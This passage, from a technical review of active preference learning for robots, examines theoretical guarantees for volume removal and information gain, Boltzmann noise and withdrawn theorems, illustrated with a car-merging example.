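- the error from non-convex optimisation, that is, from a search that can stop at a question that is not the best.

This list includes nearly every difference between the software and the 2010 setting. Setting errors aside is legitimate in a theorem, but each one needs its own argument before the bound applies to the program people actually ran.

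Even with the errors gone, the bound is loose. With batches of ten, a guarantee of 95% takes 30 times as many questions as the best plan. If that plan needed 20 questions, the bound would be 600. In practice the method did much better. Ten people answered 150 questions in a driving task and in a task where a robot tosses a ball at baskets. About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving at a fixed speed, and about 100 for reasonable tosses. Most people had similar driving preferences, but one would rather crash than leave the road, and another regarded some crashes as near-misses that were acceptable to keep speed.

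The guarantee was also a poor guide to choosing a method. In a simulation with Boltzmann noise, averaged over ten runs, all three diversified methods did significantly better than top-ten selection, even though top-ten selection has a guarantee and two of the three do not. The 2017 method needed the fewest questions in that simulation, as one would expect, since it updates after every answer.

### Continuous weights

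For a finite list of hypotheses, the bound on the number of questions contains the factor ln(1/p_min). Under a continuous prior, each weight vector has probability zero, so this factor is infinite. That makes the bound useless here but not exactly wrong, since no finite number of comparisons can single out one vector from a continuum.

The usual repair is to accept an approximate answer. Suppose it is enough to know w to within a distance e. Keep adding points to the unit ball as long as each new one is more than e from all the others. When no more fit, every place in the ball is within e of some point. Small balls of radius e/2 around the points do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + e/2. Comparing volumes in d dimensions gives

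number of points ≤ (1 + 2/e)^d

With five weights and e = 0.1, this is 21⁵, or about 4.1 million points. If all are equally likely, the factor ln(1/p_min) + 1 is about 16. Halving e raises it only to about 20. The number of weights matters much more, since the logarithm is proportional to it. With 1,000 weights and e = 0.1, the factor is about 3,000. These figures use the original factor, whose proof failed. The bound that Al-Thani and colleagues proved in 2022 is four times as large, about 65 for five weights and 12,000 for 1,000.

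Singling out one of 4.1 million points takes at least 22 yes/no questions, so with a factor of 16, greedy selection may need up to about 350. That limit is weak but still meaningful. For 1,000 weights, the same calculation gives a limit of 13 million questions, which is too high to guarantee efficiency.

Melo and Lopes had earlier used a related approach in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their system chooses a situation and asks an expert for the correct action. It replaces the continuous space of rewards with a finite, possibly very large, sample from the prior, and they prove a bound on the number of expert answers it needs.

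A grid or a sample introduces a new problem, because it almost certainly doesn't contain the true weights. Suppose the candidates for a passenger's preferred merging speed are spaced 0.5 mph apart, and the passenger's favourite is 25.2 mph. The nearest candidate is 25.0. Asked to choose between 25.0 and 25.3, a passenger who never errs picks 25.3, which is closer to 25.2. A passenger who liked 25.0 best would have picked 25.0, so binary search rules out 25.0 even though it is the best candidate on the list. Treating answers as noisy avoids this, but then the noiseless bound no longer applies.

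The other guarantee, that greedy selection achieves a fraction of the best plan's value, survives much better. The expression 1 − e^(−L/k) contains neither p_min nor the number of hypotheses. Its proof compares average gains, and an average over a continuous prior is as well defined as one over a list. The cost bound has to follow the process until nothing is left to rule out, which requires a smallest possible remainder. In a continuum there is no such remainder. (Whether volume removal is adaptive submodular when people answer at random is a separate question, and it arises for finite lists too.)

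The surviving guarantee is about volume, however, which is a poor measure of how well the software has learned the weights. In five dimensions, removing 63% of a ball's volume can leave a smaller ball with 82% of the original radius, and removing 99% can leave one with 40%. With 1,000 weights, removing 99% of the volume can leave a ball with 99.5% of the original radius.

In effect, the fraction bound carries over to continuous rewards because it doesn't require the designer to state a precision. Once the designer states one, the guarantee again depends on the number of weights. With five weights, shrinking the radius to a tenth means removing all but 1/100,000 of the volume, which takes 17 questions if each one halves the volume. The fraction bound guarantees that greedy selection will leave, on average, at most twice that remainder, but only after ln(100,000), or 11.5, times as many questions,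 which is about 196. This factor equals 5·ln(10), so it grows in proportion to the number of weights and reaches about 2,300 at 1,000 weights.

Sampling the weight vectors is a lesser problem. Golovin and Krause note that a program can make the absolute error in its estimated gains small whenever it can evaluate the objective and sample the posterior efficiently. A standard concentration inequality gives a rough bound on the error with 1,000 samples. Suppose the samples are independent, the objective uses the exact Boltzmann formula, and the pool always contains an evenly balanced question. Then, with 95% probability, every estimated share is within 0.10 of its true value over ten rounds and 500,000 candidates. At worst, the software picks a question that splits the volume about 30 to 70, and the 63% guarantee drops to 57%. But successive Metropolis samples resemble each other. If 1,000 of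 them are only as informative as 250 independent ones, the guarantee drops to 32%.

### Continuous trajectories

The software must also find the best question, or nearly. Suppose that at every step it finds one with at least 1/α of the best available gain. Golovin and Krause prove that an adaptive monotone, adaptive submodular objective then satisfies

greedy(L) ≥ (1 − e^(−L/(αk))) · best(k)

The number of questions needed for the same guarantee grows in proportion to α. With α = 2, greedy selection needs twice as many questions to guarantee 63% of the best plan's value. With α = 10 and no extra questions, it guarantees less than 10%. The theorem still applies when the search is mediocre, provided its shortfall can be quantified.

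For synthesised trajectories nobody can. A question consists of a starting state and two sequences of control commands, so the search runs over

2 × (time steps × controls per step) + size of the starting state

numbers. For a car with two controls, steering and throttle, that takes new commands ten times a second for five seconds, this is 200 numbers plus the starting state. The 2017 method searches this space with a quasi-Newton algorithm, which repeatedly moves uphill using estimates of the slope and curvature. It stops where no small change helps.

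Such a point can be much worse than the best one. For example, the most useful question might contrast overtaking a lorry with staying behind it, while the search starts from two ways of staying behind. To reach that question, the search would have to change one of them gradually into an overtaking manoeuvre, passing through trajectories that drive into the lorry. Everyone dislikes those, so a question about them removes little volume, and the search moves away from them. There is no limit on how much worse the stopping point can be than the best question, so there is no finite α to put in the formula.

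Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. Bıyık and Sadigh found that the 2017 method did poorly in a lunar-landing task and in the ball-tossing task, even though it updates after every answer, unlike the batch methods. The simulated person in these tasks made no errors. Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that the non-convex search caused the poor results. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* used short trajectories in its experiments because longer ones would have made this search intractable.

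A pre-generated pool removes the search problem. The software can score all 500,000 questions and take the best, so α is 1 apart from sampling error. But the guarantee then compares greedy selection only with plans that draw on the same pool. The batch theorem extends the guarantee to the full continuum by ignoring the sampling of trajectories, which amounts to assuming that the pool contains the best possible question.

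A random pool of 500,000 independent draws has less than a 1% chance of missing the top 0.001% of questions entirely. But if excellent questions require well-coordinated steering over several seconds, random commands will almost never produce one, and even a question in the top 0.001% may be much worse than the best. A designer who wants a guarantee over the continuum has to show that near-best questions are common enough for the pool to contain one, which is fairly easy under one model of human error.

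### When greedy selection is exactly optimal

Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, also work with continuous weights and weighted sums of features. They measure progress by entropy and conclude that, under stated conditions, no plan of any length reduces entropy more than the greedy one, which is a stronger result than a 63% guarantee.

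The model separates the correct answer Z, the option with the higher reward, from the recorded answer Y. The weights and the question determine Z. Random noise then turns Z into Y, with error rates that depend only on Z. A person who errs 12% of the time errs at that rate whether the options are nearly equal or far apart, and each error is independent of earlier ones. The model doesn't cover the swapped-buttons example, where greedy information gain failed, because one hidden fact corrupts every answer in that example.

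The main step is the *noise separation equality*. Writing H(w | Y) for the entropy of the weights that remains, on average, once Y is known, it says

H(w | Y) = H(w | Z) + H(Z | Y)

In words, the uncertainty about the weights after a noisy answer is what would remain after the correct answer, plus the uncertainty about which answer was correct. The proof computes the joint uncertainty about w and Z, given Y, in two ways:

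H(w | Y) + H(Z | w, Y) = H(Z | Y) + H(w | Z, Y)

On the left, H(Z | w, Y) is zero because the weights determine the correct answer. On the right, H(w | Z, Y) equals H(w | Z) because the recorded answer adds no information about the weights once Z is known. Substituting both gives the equality.

The drop in entropy from one question is H(w) − H(w | Y). Learning the correct answer lowers the entropy of the weights by exactly H(Z), again because the weights determine Z. Substituting this into the equality gives

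information gain = H(Z) − H(Z | Y)

The weights no longer appear on the right-hand side, so the gain depends only on the noise and on how the current posterior divides between the two possible correct answers. If the person errs 12% of the time whichever answer is correct, the gain is largest when the split is even, at 0.47 bits. Pallone and colleagues call this maximum the *channel capacity*, after the corresponding quantity for a noisy telephone line.

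Each question yields at most 0.47 bits, whatever came before it, so K questions yield at most 0.47K bits under any plan. If an evenly balanced question exists at every step, greedy selection gains 0.47 bits each time and reaches that limit. This argument doesn't rely on adaptive submodularity, because the best available gain is the same at every step.

Continuity helps by making it possible to find a balanced question, one that splits the posterior in half. A comparison cuts the space of weights with a flat boundary through the origin, whose direction depends on the difference between the two options' features. Suppose one such cut puts 30% of the posterior on the side where the first option is better. Swapping the options changes that share to 70%. If the posterior has a density, the share changes continuously as the cut rotates from the first position to the second, so it must pass through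 50%. A designer who can build options freely within some region of feature space can always produce that cut, but a short, fixed list of options may not contain a balanced question.

Lopsided errors can call for an uneven split, which is sometimes unavailable. For example, every cut through the origin divides a normal distribution centred there in half. Pallone and colleagues show that in such cases entropy can still fall by a constant amount per question, at a rate within a constant factor of the best.

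With 12% errors, a question that splits the posterior 60 to 40 gains 96% of the maximum information, and one that splits it 70 to 30 gains 86%. If the software finds a 60–40 question every time, it achieves at least 96% of what the best plan could, without multiplying by a further 63%. A large pool works well as long as some of its questions divide the posterior reasonably evenly. Finding such questions gets harder as the posterior narrows, because fewer of the pool's questions divide it at all.

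The rate also compares well with the discretised bounds. Reducing a volume by a factor of 100,000, as in the five-weight example, corresponds to 16.6 bits and takes about 36 questions. Reaching the same precision with 1,000 weights takes about 7,000 questions, whereas the grid calculation gave an upper bound of 13 million.

Like volume, entropy does not measure the direction in which the uncertainty lies. Suppose a passenger has a preferred speed and a preferred gap to the car in front. Ten balanced questions about speed alone reduce entropy as fast as any plan can, yet leave the gap completely unknown. The theorem treats all balanced questions as equally good. Pallone and colleagues therefore also study the chance of wrongly predicting the person's answer to a new, random question. They prove that this error cannot become small unless entropy falls, but falling entropy does not guarantee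 a small error. For two-option test questions, their lower bound on the error is never above zero.

Their simulations suggest that the gap is small in practice. They used 13,108 physics papers as the options and described each by its mix of topics. At each step they drew 15 papers at random and chose the best question among those. Across 100 simulated readers, greedy entropy reduction predicted preferences about as well as a rule that directly minimised the prediction error after the next answer, and it needed far less computation.

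Continuity makes it impossible to count questions until exact identification and hard to certify a search over trajectories. The fraction bound still holds, though, and continuity can even make greedy selection optimal. That optimality depends heavily on the assumption about errors. The rotation argument fixes only the direction of the difference between two options, so the options may be almost identical. A choice between merging at 24.9 and 25.1 mph provides almost no information under the Boltzmann model, but it provides 0.47 bits if every question has a 12% error rate.

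The proof fails under the Boltzmann model because one step requires that the recorded answer add no information once the correct answer is known. For example, two passengers may both prefer 30 mph to 20, one strongly (w = 1) and one mildly (w = 0.1). The correct answer is the same for both, but the first says "20" by mistake 12% of the time and the second 45% of the time. Hearing "20" therefore multiplies the odds that the passenger has the mild preference rather than the strong one by almost four.

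## 2019 to 2021: identical trajectories, Boltzmann noise and a withdrawn theorem

Suppose a robot shows someone the same trajectory twice and asks which they prefer. Under the Boltzmann model, they pick each copy half the time regardless of their preferences, so the answer contains no information about the reward weights. *Asking Easy Questions* proved in 2019 that no question removes more volume than this one. Sadigh and colleagues' 2017 bound is about volume, so the result raises doubts about how useful that bound is.

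### The same trajectory twice

Take a question with K options, and let p₁, …, p_K be the probabilities of the K answers, averaged over the current posterior. If the person gives answer i, a share pᵢ of the volume remains. This happens with probability pᵢ, so the expected share removed is

1 − (p₁² + … + p_K²)

The probabilities add up to one, so the sum of their squares is at least 1/K, with equality when they are all equal. This means no question can remove more than 1 − 1/K of the volume. If the K options are identical, the Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 1/K under every w, so the averages are also 1/K and the question reaches this maximum.

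(The published proof averages the squared probabilities over w, whereas volume removal squares the averages. The theorem is true of both expressions, but under the published one a clear, informative question would score close to zero.)

In the merging example, the software starts with two equally likely candidates, w = 1 and w = −1. It shows the passenger the same 25 mph merge twice, and the passenger picks the first copy. That answer had a 50% chance under each candidate, so each one's mass falls from 0.50 to 0.25, which removes half the volume. After rescaling, the posterior is still 0.50 and 0.50. After n such questions the software has removed 1 − 2⁻ⁿ of the volume, or 99.9% for ten questions, but the answers have provided no information about the passenger's preferred speed.

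Useful questions score worse:

| Two questions in a row | Average volume removed | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph against 25 mph, twice | 75% | 0 bits |
| 30 mph against 20 mph, twice | 67% | 0.69 bits |

The two kinds of question tie at first, since each removes half the volume. After one answer about 30 and 20 mph, the software can partly predict the next answer to that question, so asking it again removes less. An empty question still removes half, because its answer never becomes predictable.

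### What the volume bound guarantees

The 2010 proof still works under Boltzmann noise. Let a be the mass that would remain after the answer "A", and b the mass after "B". Under the Boltzmann model, a and b add up to the current mass, and the expected removal is 2ab/(a + b), the same formula as for ruled-out probability. Every further answer multiplies the mass at each w by a number between 0 and 1, so neither a nor b can rise, and the expected removal cannot rise either. As long as people's answers are independent of each other once w is fixed, volume removal is therefore adaptive submodular even when the answers are noisy, and the 63% guarantee holds.

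A plan made up entirely of identical pairs is exactly optimal, so it does much better than 63%. The volume that remains after a series of answers equals the probability that the software assigned to that series in advance. With k two-option questions there are 2ᵏ possible series, so by the argument above no plan can remove more than 1 − 2⁻ᵏ of the volume on average, and identical pairs remove exactly that much.

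Volume removal therefore measures how unpredictable the answers are. If people never erred, answers would be unpredictable only because the robot did not know w, and volume would be a reasonable measure of progress. When people do err, the measure also includes their randomness. Bıyık and colleagues conceded in 2020 that the volume bound "does not say much about the learning performance", because it refers to the unnormalised distribution.

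### Which formula scored the questions

The proof needs the probabilities of the answers to add up to one for every w. Boltzmann probabilities do, but the replacement formula min(1, exp(U)) does not, and under it identical pairs remove nothing. With the two candidates above, the formulas compare as follows:

| Question | Volume removed, Boltzmann | Volume removed, replacement | Information gain |
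|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or 25 mph | 50% | 0% | 0 bits |
| 24.9 or 25.1 mph | 50% | 2% | 0.0003 bits |
| 24 or 26 mph | 50% | 16% | 0.03 bits |
| 20 or 30 mph | 50% | 43% | 0.47 bits |

The replacement is a cruder model of the passenger than the Boltzmann formula, but it ranks the questions correctly here, whereas the Boltzmann formula scores them equally. It removes probability mass only from candidates that favor the other option, and removes more the more strongly they favor it.

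The formula a program used to score its questions therefore matters. In 2018 Bıyık and Sadigh used the same symbol for the choice probability in their selection rule and their sampling formula. If their program used the replacement in both places, it ranked identical pairs last. *Asking Easy Questions* uses Boltzmann probabilities throughout, as do the 2020 journal paper and Bıyık's 2022 thesis where they repeat the theorem. The theorem is thus a sound objection to volume removal as these later works define it, but it does not show that the 2018 software tended to choose uninformative questions.

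*Asking Easy Questions* offers another explanation for why volume removal worked in practice. A search over continuous trajectories usually stops at a local optimum, which can be more informative than the global one. If so, the imperfect search that left the 2017 bound without a usable α also kept the method from asking uninformative questions, and a better search would have made the robot learn less. A program that picks the best of 500,000 random pairs lacks this protection, and although exact duplicates are rare in a random pool, near-duplicates may not be.

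### Errors that depend on the question

Identical trajectories are the extreme case of a more common problem. If everyone errs 12% of the time on every question, all evenly balanced questions are equally good. Under the Boltzmann model the error rate is

1 / (1 + exp(|utility difference|))

and it varies greatly from one question to the next. The last column below gives the information in one answer when two equally likely candidates have opposite preferences of the stated strength.

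| Utility difference | Error rate | Information in one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 bits |
| 0.2 | 45% | 0.007 bits |
| 1 | 27% | 0.16 bits |
| 2 | 12% | 0.47 bits |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.94 bits |

A person who chooses the better option with probability 0.55 gives less than 0.01 bits of information per answer, so it would take more than 60 such answers to match one answer at a utility difference of 2.

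The robot can consider both answers about equally likely for two reasons. The remaining candidates may strongly favour different options, or each may value the two options almost equally. A rule that only tries to split the posterior in half doesn't distinguish between these cases. As the posterior narrows, a question that splits it in half tends towards the second case, because the dividing line runs through the middle of the remaining candidates and they all lie close to it.

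This means that a precise estimate takes a great many answers. Suppose the passenger likes 25 mph best, and the software repeatedly asks about 30 and 20 mph, the most informative pair for this passenger. After n answers, the observed frequency of "30" is typically off by 0.5/√n. The Boltzmann curve has a slope of 1/4 near a tie, so the error in the utility difference is 2/√n. The utility difference is 2w, so the error in w is 1/√n. To locate the favourite speed to within 0.1 mph, or 0.02 on the scale of w, the software needs about 2,500 answers. If the error rate were a constant 12%, each answer to a well-chosen question would provide 0.47 bits, and about 14 answers would be enough to place the favourite speed in one of a hundred intervals.

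The comparison depends on how much the passenger cares. If every utility difference were ten times as large, about 25 answers would give the same precision. A passenger whose preferences are hard to infer because they are nearly indifferent also loses little from a wrong choice. Merging at 25.1 instead of 25 mph lowers this passenger's reward by 0.0002 units, compared with 0.5 for merging at 30. Much of what Boltzmann noise obscures is therefore not worth learning for this merge, although the same weights may matter more in another situation.

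These varying error rates are also why the theorem of Pallone and colleagues does not cover Boltzmann answers and why separability vanishes at a tie.

### Subtracting the person's uncertainty

*Asking Easy Questions* proposes information gain as the remedy and describes it as the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's uncertainty. Among questions with two options, volume removal gives the same ranking as the robot's uncertainty alone. Information gain also penalizes questions the person would find hard.

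The paper illustrates this with two questions. In question A, every candidate is indifferent between the options. In question B, half the candidates would almost certainly choose one option, and the other half would almost certainly choose the other. Both questions remove half the volume. Question A provides no information, because the robot's uncertainty and the person's are both 1 bit, and subtracting one from the other leaves zero. Question B provides nearly a full bit. Identical trajectories are therefore the best possible question under volume removal but the worst possible under information gain, since information gain is never negative and theirs is zero.

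The new rule is about as fast to compute as the old one. The robot draws sample weight vectors from the posterior and computes the probability of each answer under each sample. It then takes the entropy of the average probabilities and subtracts the average of the entropies computed for each sample. For both rules, computation time grows in proportion to the number of samples times the number of answers.

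*Asking Easy Questions* acknowledges that the penalty is only as accurate as the choice model. A robot that overestimates how consistent people are will also overestimate how well they can answer close questions.

### Simulations and a user study

The researchers compared the two rules on four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, driving, ball tossing, and reaching with the arm of a Fetch robot. For each task they drew 100 random reward functions and simulated people who answered according to the Boltzmann model. Both rules chose from a pool of 500,000 random pairs, so neither could benefit from a search that stopped early. They measured success by *alignment*, the average cosine of the angle between the true weights and weights sampled from the posterior.

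Information gain learned faster in all four tasks. It also led to fewer wrong answers, meaning choices of the option with the lower reward. The table gives the average number per simulated person:

| Task | Information gain | Volume removal |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Driving | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Ball tossing | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| Robot arm | 3.5 | 5.1 |

Random questions led to only slightly more wrong answers than information gain did, so information gain's questions were about as easy as random ones, while volume removal's were unusually hard. In a further test on the first three tasks, the researchers used information gain and volume removal to search the continuous space of trajectories, and information gain again learned faster.

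They also tried a third answer, "About Equal". Its model has a parameter δ, the smallest difference that a person can notice. If U is the utility of A minus the utility of B, then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − U))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + U))

P(About Equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B)

With δ = 0, this reduces to the ordinary Boltzmann model. The experiments used δ = 1. A person who sees two equally good options then answers "About Equal" 46% of the time and picks each option 27% of the time. At a utility difference of 2, they pick the better option 73% of the time and the worse one 5% of the time, compared with 12% for the worse one when "About Equal" isn't available.

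The third answer reduced mistakes under both rules. Depending on the task, simulated people gave 1.1 to 1.7 wrong answers under information gain and 2.0 to 2.8 under volume removal. They answered "About Equal" 6 to 9 times under information gain and about 11 times under volume removal. The robot learned faster with the third answer under both rules, and information gain still outperformed volume removal. In another simulation, the robot had to estimate δ along with the weights, and the third answer still helped.

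*Asking Easy Questions* says the third answer stops identical pairs from being the best question for volume removal. This is narrowly true at δ = 1, where the identical pair removes 64% of the volume and no question with three answers can remove more than 67%. At δ = 0.69, the three answers are equally likely when the trajectories match, so the identical pair is optimal again. Its information gain is zero for every δ, because the answer never depends on w.

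The user study had 15 participants for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real Fetch robot. Participants first ranked the features of the task in plain language, to encourage consistency. Each then answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each one. After every question they rated how easy it was to choose, on a scale from 1 to 7, and said whether they could tell the options apart.

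People found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three settings. Volume removal produced several pairs that participants could not tell apart, significantly more than information gain did in driving and tossing. At the end, the researchers showed each participant one driving and one tossing trajectory optimised for each learned reward, and participants significantly preferred those from information gain. The study had no random-question baseline, so it does not measure how much active selection helps.

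*APReL* (2021), a paper on a software library for learning rewards from comparisons, summarises these findings by calling the volume removal problem ill-posed.

### A guarantee claimed and dropped

*Asking Easy Questions* claimed that information gain has "the same theoretical guarantees" as volume removal. Its second theorem states that, if the set of queries is finite and sampling errors are ignored, greedy questioning is at least 1 − ε times as informative as the best sequence after ln(1/ε) times as many questions. The three-sentence proof applies the 1978 result of Nemhauser and colleagues, on the grounds that the information a set of queries provides about w is submodular and never falls as the set grows. The theorem appears in both the preprint and the version published at the 2019 Conference on Robot Learning.

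Bıyık and colleagues drop the theorem from the journal version, which incorporates much of the same work. They remark instead that information gain provides no theoretical guarantee, since it is submodular but not adaptive submodular. Bıyık's thesis repeats the remark. In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) also warn that greedy information gain is not necessarily within a constant factor of the best plan. They explain in an appendix that the guarantee holds if the robot selects all its queries before seeing any answers, but fails once queries depend on earlier answers.

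### Sets of questions and sequences of answers

The 2019 proof is correct for a set of questions that the robot fixes in advance. Let S be such a set. Adding a question q to it raises the information about w by

H(answer to q | answers to S) − H(answer to q | w)

The second term does not depend on S, because the answers are independent once w is fixed. The first term averages over all the answers the person might give to the questions in S. On average, knowing more answers never makes another answer harder to predict, so this term cannot rise as S grows. Information is therefore submodular over sets, and a greedily built set of ten questions provides at least 63% of the information in the best set of ten. This guarantee is valid for a batch, though computing the information exactly means considering 1,024 possible series of answers.

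But the robot in *Asking Easy Questions* updates its posterior after each answer and before choosing the next question. Its gains therefore depend on the person's actual answers, as do those of the best adaptive plan, the natural benchmark for it. In this setting, the 2010 theorem requires more than gains that fall on average.

To see the difference, suppose one candidate reward function has a probability of 0.9 and makes A better than B by 2, and the other has a probability of 0.1 and makes B better than A by 2. The robot can ask about A and B as often as it likes, and the person's errors are independent.

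| Situation | Chance of arising | Probability of the leading candidate | Gain from asking (again) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | – | 0.90 | 0.19 bits |
| After "A" | 80% | 0.99 | 0.03 bits |
| After "B" | 20% | 0.55 | 0.47 bits |

The average gain after one answer is 0.12 bits, which is less than 0.19, as submodularity over sets requires. But after the surprising answer "B", the robot is almost as uncertain as it can be, and the gain from asking again more than doubles, which violates adaptive submodularity. In the same situation, the gain for volume removal falls from 0.31 of the original volume to 0.10, as the theorem requires.

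The noiseless example about comfort, speed and fuel showed the same effect, and adding noise does not remove it. The effect will occur with any robot that is fairly confident and sometimes gets a surprising answer.

### What the failed proof leaves open

The greedy proof bounds the gain from each later question in the best plan by what that question would gain if asked now. In the example that bound is 0.19 bits, but after "B" the question gains 0.47 bits, so the step is invalid. Greedy selection can still do well when the inequality fails. Here it is exactly optimal, because the robot has only one question to choose from and all plans of the same length are identical.

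Myers and colleagues cite the 2010 paper by Golovin, Krause and Ray for cases where greedy information gain is much worse than the best plan. The swapped-buttons construction relies on one hidden fact that corrupts many answers at once and is left out of the objective. A robot that learns only w, from answers that are independent once w is fixed, does not face that problem. The construction is a good reason not to expect a guarantee for information gain in general, but it is weak evidence about ordinary trajectory comparisons.

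A designer can also bound the loss without adaptive submodularity. If no available question has a utility difference above 2 for any candidate, no answer can carry more than 0.47 bits, whatever the posterior. Ten questions then yield at most 4.7 bits under any plan, so greedy selection that gains 3 bits on average over ten questions achieves at least 63% of the best plan's gain. The bound weakens as the robot learns, because each question gains less while the maximum stays at 0.47 bits.

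The proof of another theorem in the 2020 journal paper also assumes more about greedy selection than it establishes. Bıyık and colleagues state that a robot gains at least as much information if it collects demonstrations first and asks its comparison questions afterwards. Their proof assumes that the greedy questions chosen after the demonstrations yield at least as much information in total as the questions the robot would have chosen without them. This is true of a single question, since greedy selection picks the most informative one, but over several questions another series could yield more in total than the greedy one. In their simulations, with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, starting with the demonstration was consistently better, but the differences were small.

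In experiments by Myers and colleagues, whether a method had a guarantee revealed little about how well it performed. They studied a harder problem, in which people rank six trajectories at a time and the rankings come from two reward functions but aren't labeled by function. Six identical trajectories would make all 720 rankings equally likely, so a single question could remove 99.9% of the volume. The researchers simulated 75 pairs of people, who answered 15 ranking questions about a lunar-landing game or a robot arm placing a banana on a shelf.

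In the landing game, volume removal did worse than random questions, although Myers and colleagues note that it satisfies adaptive submodularity. Information gain does not satisfy it, but needed about 35% less data than random questions and about 60% less than volume removal to predict new answers equally well. With the robot arm, it needed about 25% less data than either. The researchers then compared information gain with random questions in tests with real people, leaving out volume removal because it had done worse than random questions in simulation. In the landing game, with 24 participants, information gain needed 9 or 10 questions to match the result of 15 random ones. With the robot arm and 26 participants, it needed about 10% fewer questions.

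## 2019 to 2026: what robot learning selects for instead

Volume removal and information gain both measure what a robot has learned about the reward weights. The passenger in the merging example sees only how fast the car merges, and many different weights produce the same speed. From 2019 on, several robotics papers chose questions by how the answers would affect the robot's behavior. Others made question selection fast enough for people to tolerate the wait, or extended it to rewards that a weighted sum of simple features cannot express. Most of these papers offer no proof that greedy selection is near-optimal, though two still state a guarantee.

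### Weights that lead to the same path

Suppose the car can merge at only three speeds: 20, 25 or 30 mph. With the reward w·x − x²/2, 30 mph is best if w is above 1/2, 20 mph is best if w is below −1/2, and 25 mph is best in between. The possible weights therefore fall into three groups, and the car only needs to know which group contains the true weight. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019) call such a group an *equivalence region*, meaning the set of all weights for which the same path is best, in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*.

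This study considers a mobile robot in a factory. A user draws rules on a map, such as one-way roads, speed limits and areas to avoid, and the robot has to learn how much delay the user would accept to keep each rule. The cost of a path is its travel time plus a penalty for each rule it breaks. The penalties are set by weights that the robot doesn't know. The user compares two paths at a time.

Each comparison divides the weights into those that favour the first path and those that favour the second. The robot gives the answer "first" a probability that depends on the region:

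- p, if all the weights in the region favour the first path;
- 1 − p, if they all favour the second;
- 1/2, if the region contains both kinds.

Here p is the user's assumed accuracy, for example 0.9. In the merging example, the question "25 or 30?" divides the weights at 1/2, on the border between two regions. The question "20 or 30?" divides them at 0, in the middle of the 25 mph region, so that region gets a probability of 1/2. The robot greedily picks the comparison with the largest expected drop in unnormalised posterior mass, summed over the regions.

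Wilde and colleagues tested this on the layout of a real industrial facility, with 26 to 52 rules drawn by recruited users and simulated answers that were about 90% accurate. In 180 trials of 30 questions each, the robot settled on the right path 70% of the time, against 40% for volume removal. When 20% of the answers were wrong, these figures fell to 42% and 20%. The regions vary greatly in size, and volume removal often removed a large volume of weights without changing the relative standing of the candidate paths.

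The list of regions is finite, which the 2010 bounds on the number of questions require, but it can be too long to write down. If the robot can go left or right around each of 30 obstacles, there are 2³⁰ routes, or about a billion, and with enough rules on the map each is best under some weights. Wilde and colleagues prove that even counting the regions is #P-hard, so a fast way to count them would also solve every NP problem quickly. Their program samples weights and keeps the distinct paths it finds, so the robot can never offer the user's favourite path if the sample misses it.

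### The condition on the proof

An appendix to the 2019 paper claims that the objective is adaptive submodular and therefore has the 63% guarantee. The objective is adaptive submodular because the probabilities of the two answers add up to one in every region, which is also why volume removal is adaptive submodular under Boltzmann noise.

But the claim holds only if the robot is free to choose both paths in a comparison. In the algorithm that Wilde and colleagues ran, one option is always the path the robot is currently following. This suits a factory, where the robot keeps working and the user gives feedback when convenient. The greedy proof, however, compares the next question with every question in the best plan, as if the robot could ask any of them immediately. A car that currently merges at 20 mph cannot ask the user to compare 25 and 30 mph until it merges at one of those speeds. For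 this algorithm, the paper proves only that the robot eventually settles on the right region if the user is right more than half the time, and gives no bound on how long this takes.

Even with a free choice of paths, the guarantee covers the mass removed, not knowledge of the best path. Suppose the three merging speeds are equally likely to be best and p is 0.9:

| Question | Mass removed | Information about the best speed |
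|---|---|---|
| 20 or 30 mph? | 50% | 0.35 bits |
| 25 or 30 mph? | 46% | 0.48 bits |

The greedy rule picks the first question, which is less informative. Its answer is harder to predict partly because people who like 25 mph best could answer either way, and the objective counts that unpredictability as progress, just as volume removal does. A follow-up paper, *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020), acknowledges a related weakness. Sometimes every available question changes the robot's belief about only a few regions, and learning is slow.

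### The most expensive mistake

The 2020 paper replaces regions with a measure of how much a mistake would cost. Suppose the robot settles on path P, but the user's true weights are w_Q, for which path Q is best. The *regret* is

r(P, w_Q) = cost of P under w_Q / cost of Q under w_Q

If the user's best path costs 60 and P costs 90 under the same weights, the regret is 1.5. The rule considers pairs of sampled weight vectors, w_P and w_Q, and shows the user the best path for each. It picks the pair that maximises

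P(w_P) · P(w_Q) · [ r(P, w_Q) + r(Q, w_P) ]

where P(w_P) and P(w_Q) are the current posterior probabilities. The chosen paths therefore belong to two plausible users, each of whom would be very unhappy with the other's path.

For rewards, regret is simpler to measure by subtraction. In the merging example, if two candidates' best speeds are a and b on the scale of x, the bracket becomes (a − b)². When all speeds from 20 to 30 mph are equally plausible, the first question is "20 or 30?". The paper assumes 85% accuracy, so after the answer "30", candidates with best speeds above 25 mph get a relative weight of 0.85 and the others 0.15. Repeating the question would score 0.85 × 0.15 × 4 = 0.51, while "25 or 30?" scores 0.85 × 0.85 × 1 = 0.72, so the rule selects "25 or 30?" next.

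Subtraction also avoids a flaw in the published formula. Two identical paths have a regret of 1 in each direction, so the sum in brackets is 2 instead of 0. Suppose two candidates have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the regret between them is 1.5 both ways. Showing their two paths scores 0.16 × 3 = 0.48, but showing the likelier candidate's path twice scores 0.64 × 2 = 1.28. A program that followed the formula literally would show the same path twice, which can't reveal a preference. In their driving experiments, Wilde and colleagues used a version for rewards that gives identical paths a score of zero.

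The paper calls the rule a heuristic and proves nothing about how close it comes to the best plan. The 2010 theorem does not apply directly, because it covers rules that maximise the expected gain from the next answer. This rule is based only on how costly the current disagreement is, and does not compute how an answer would change that disagreement.

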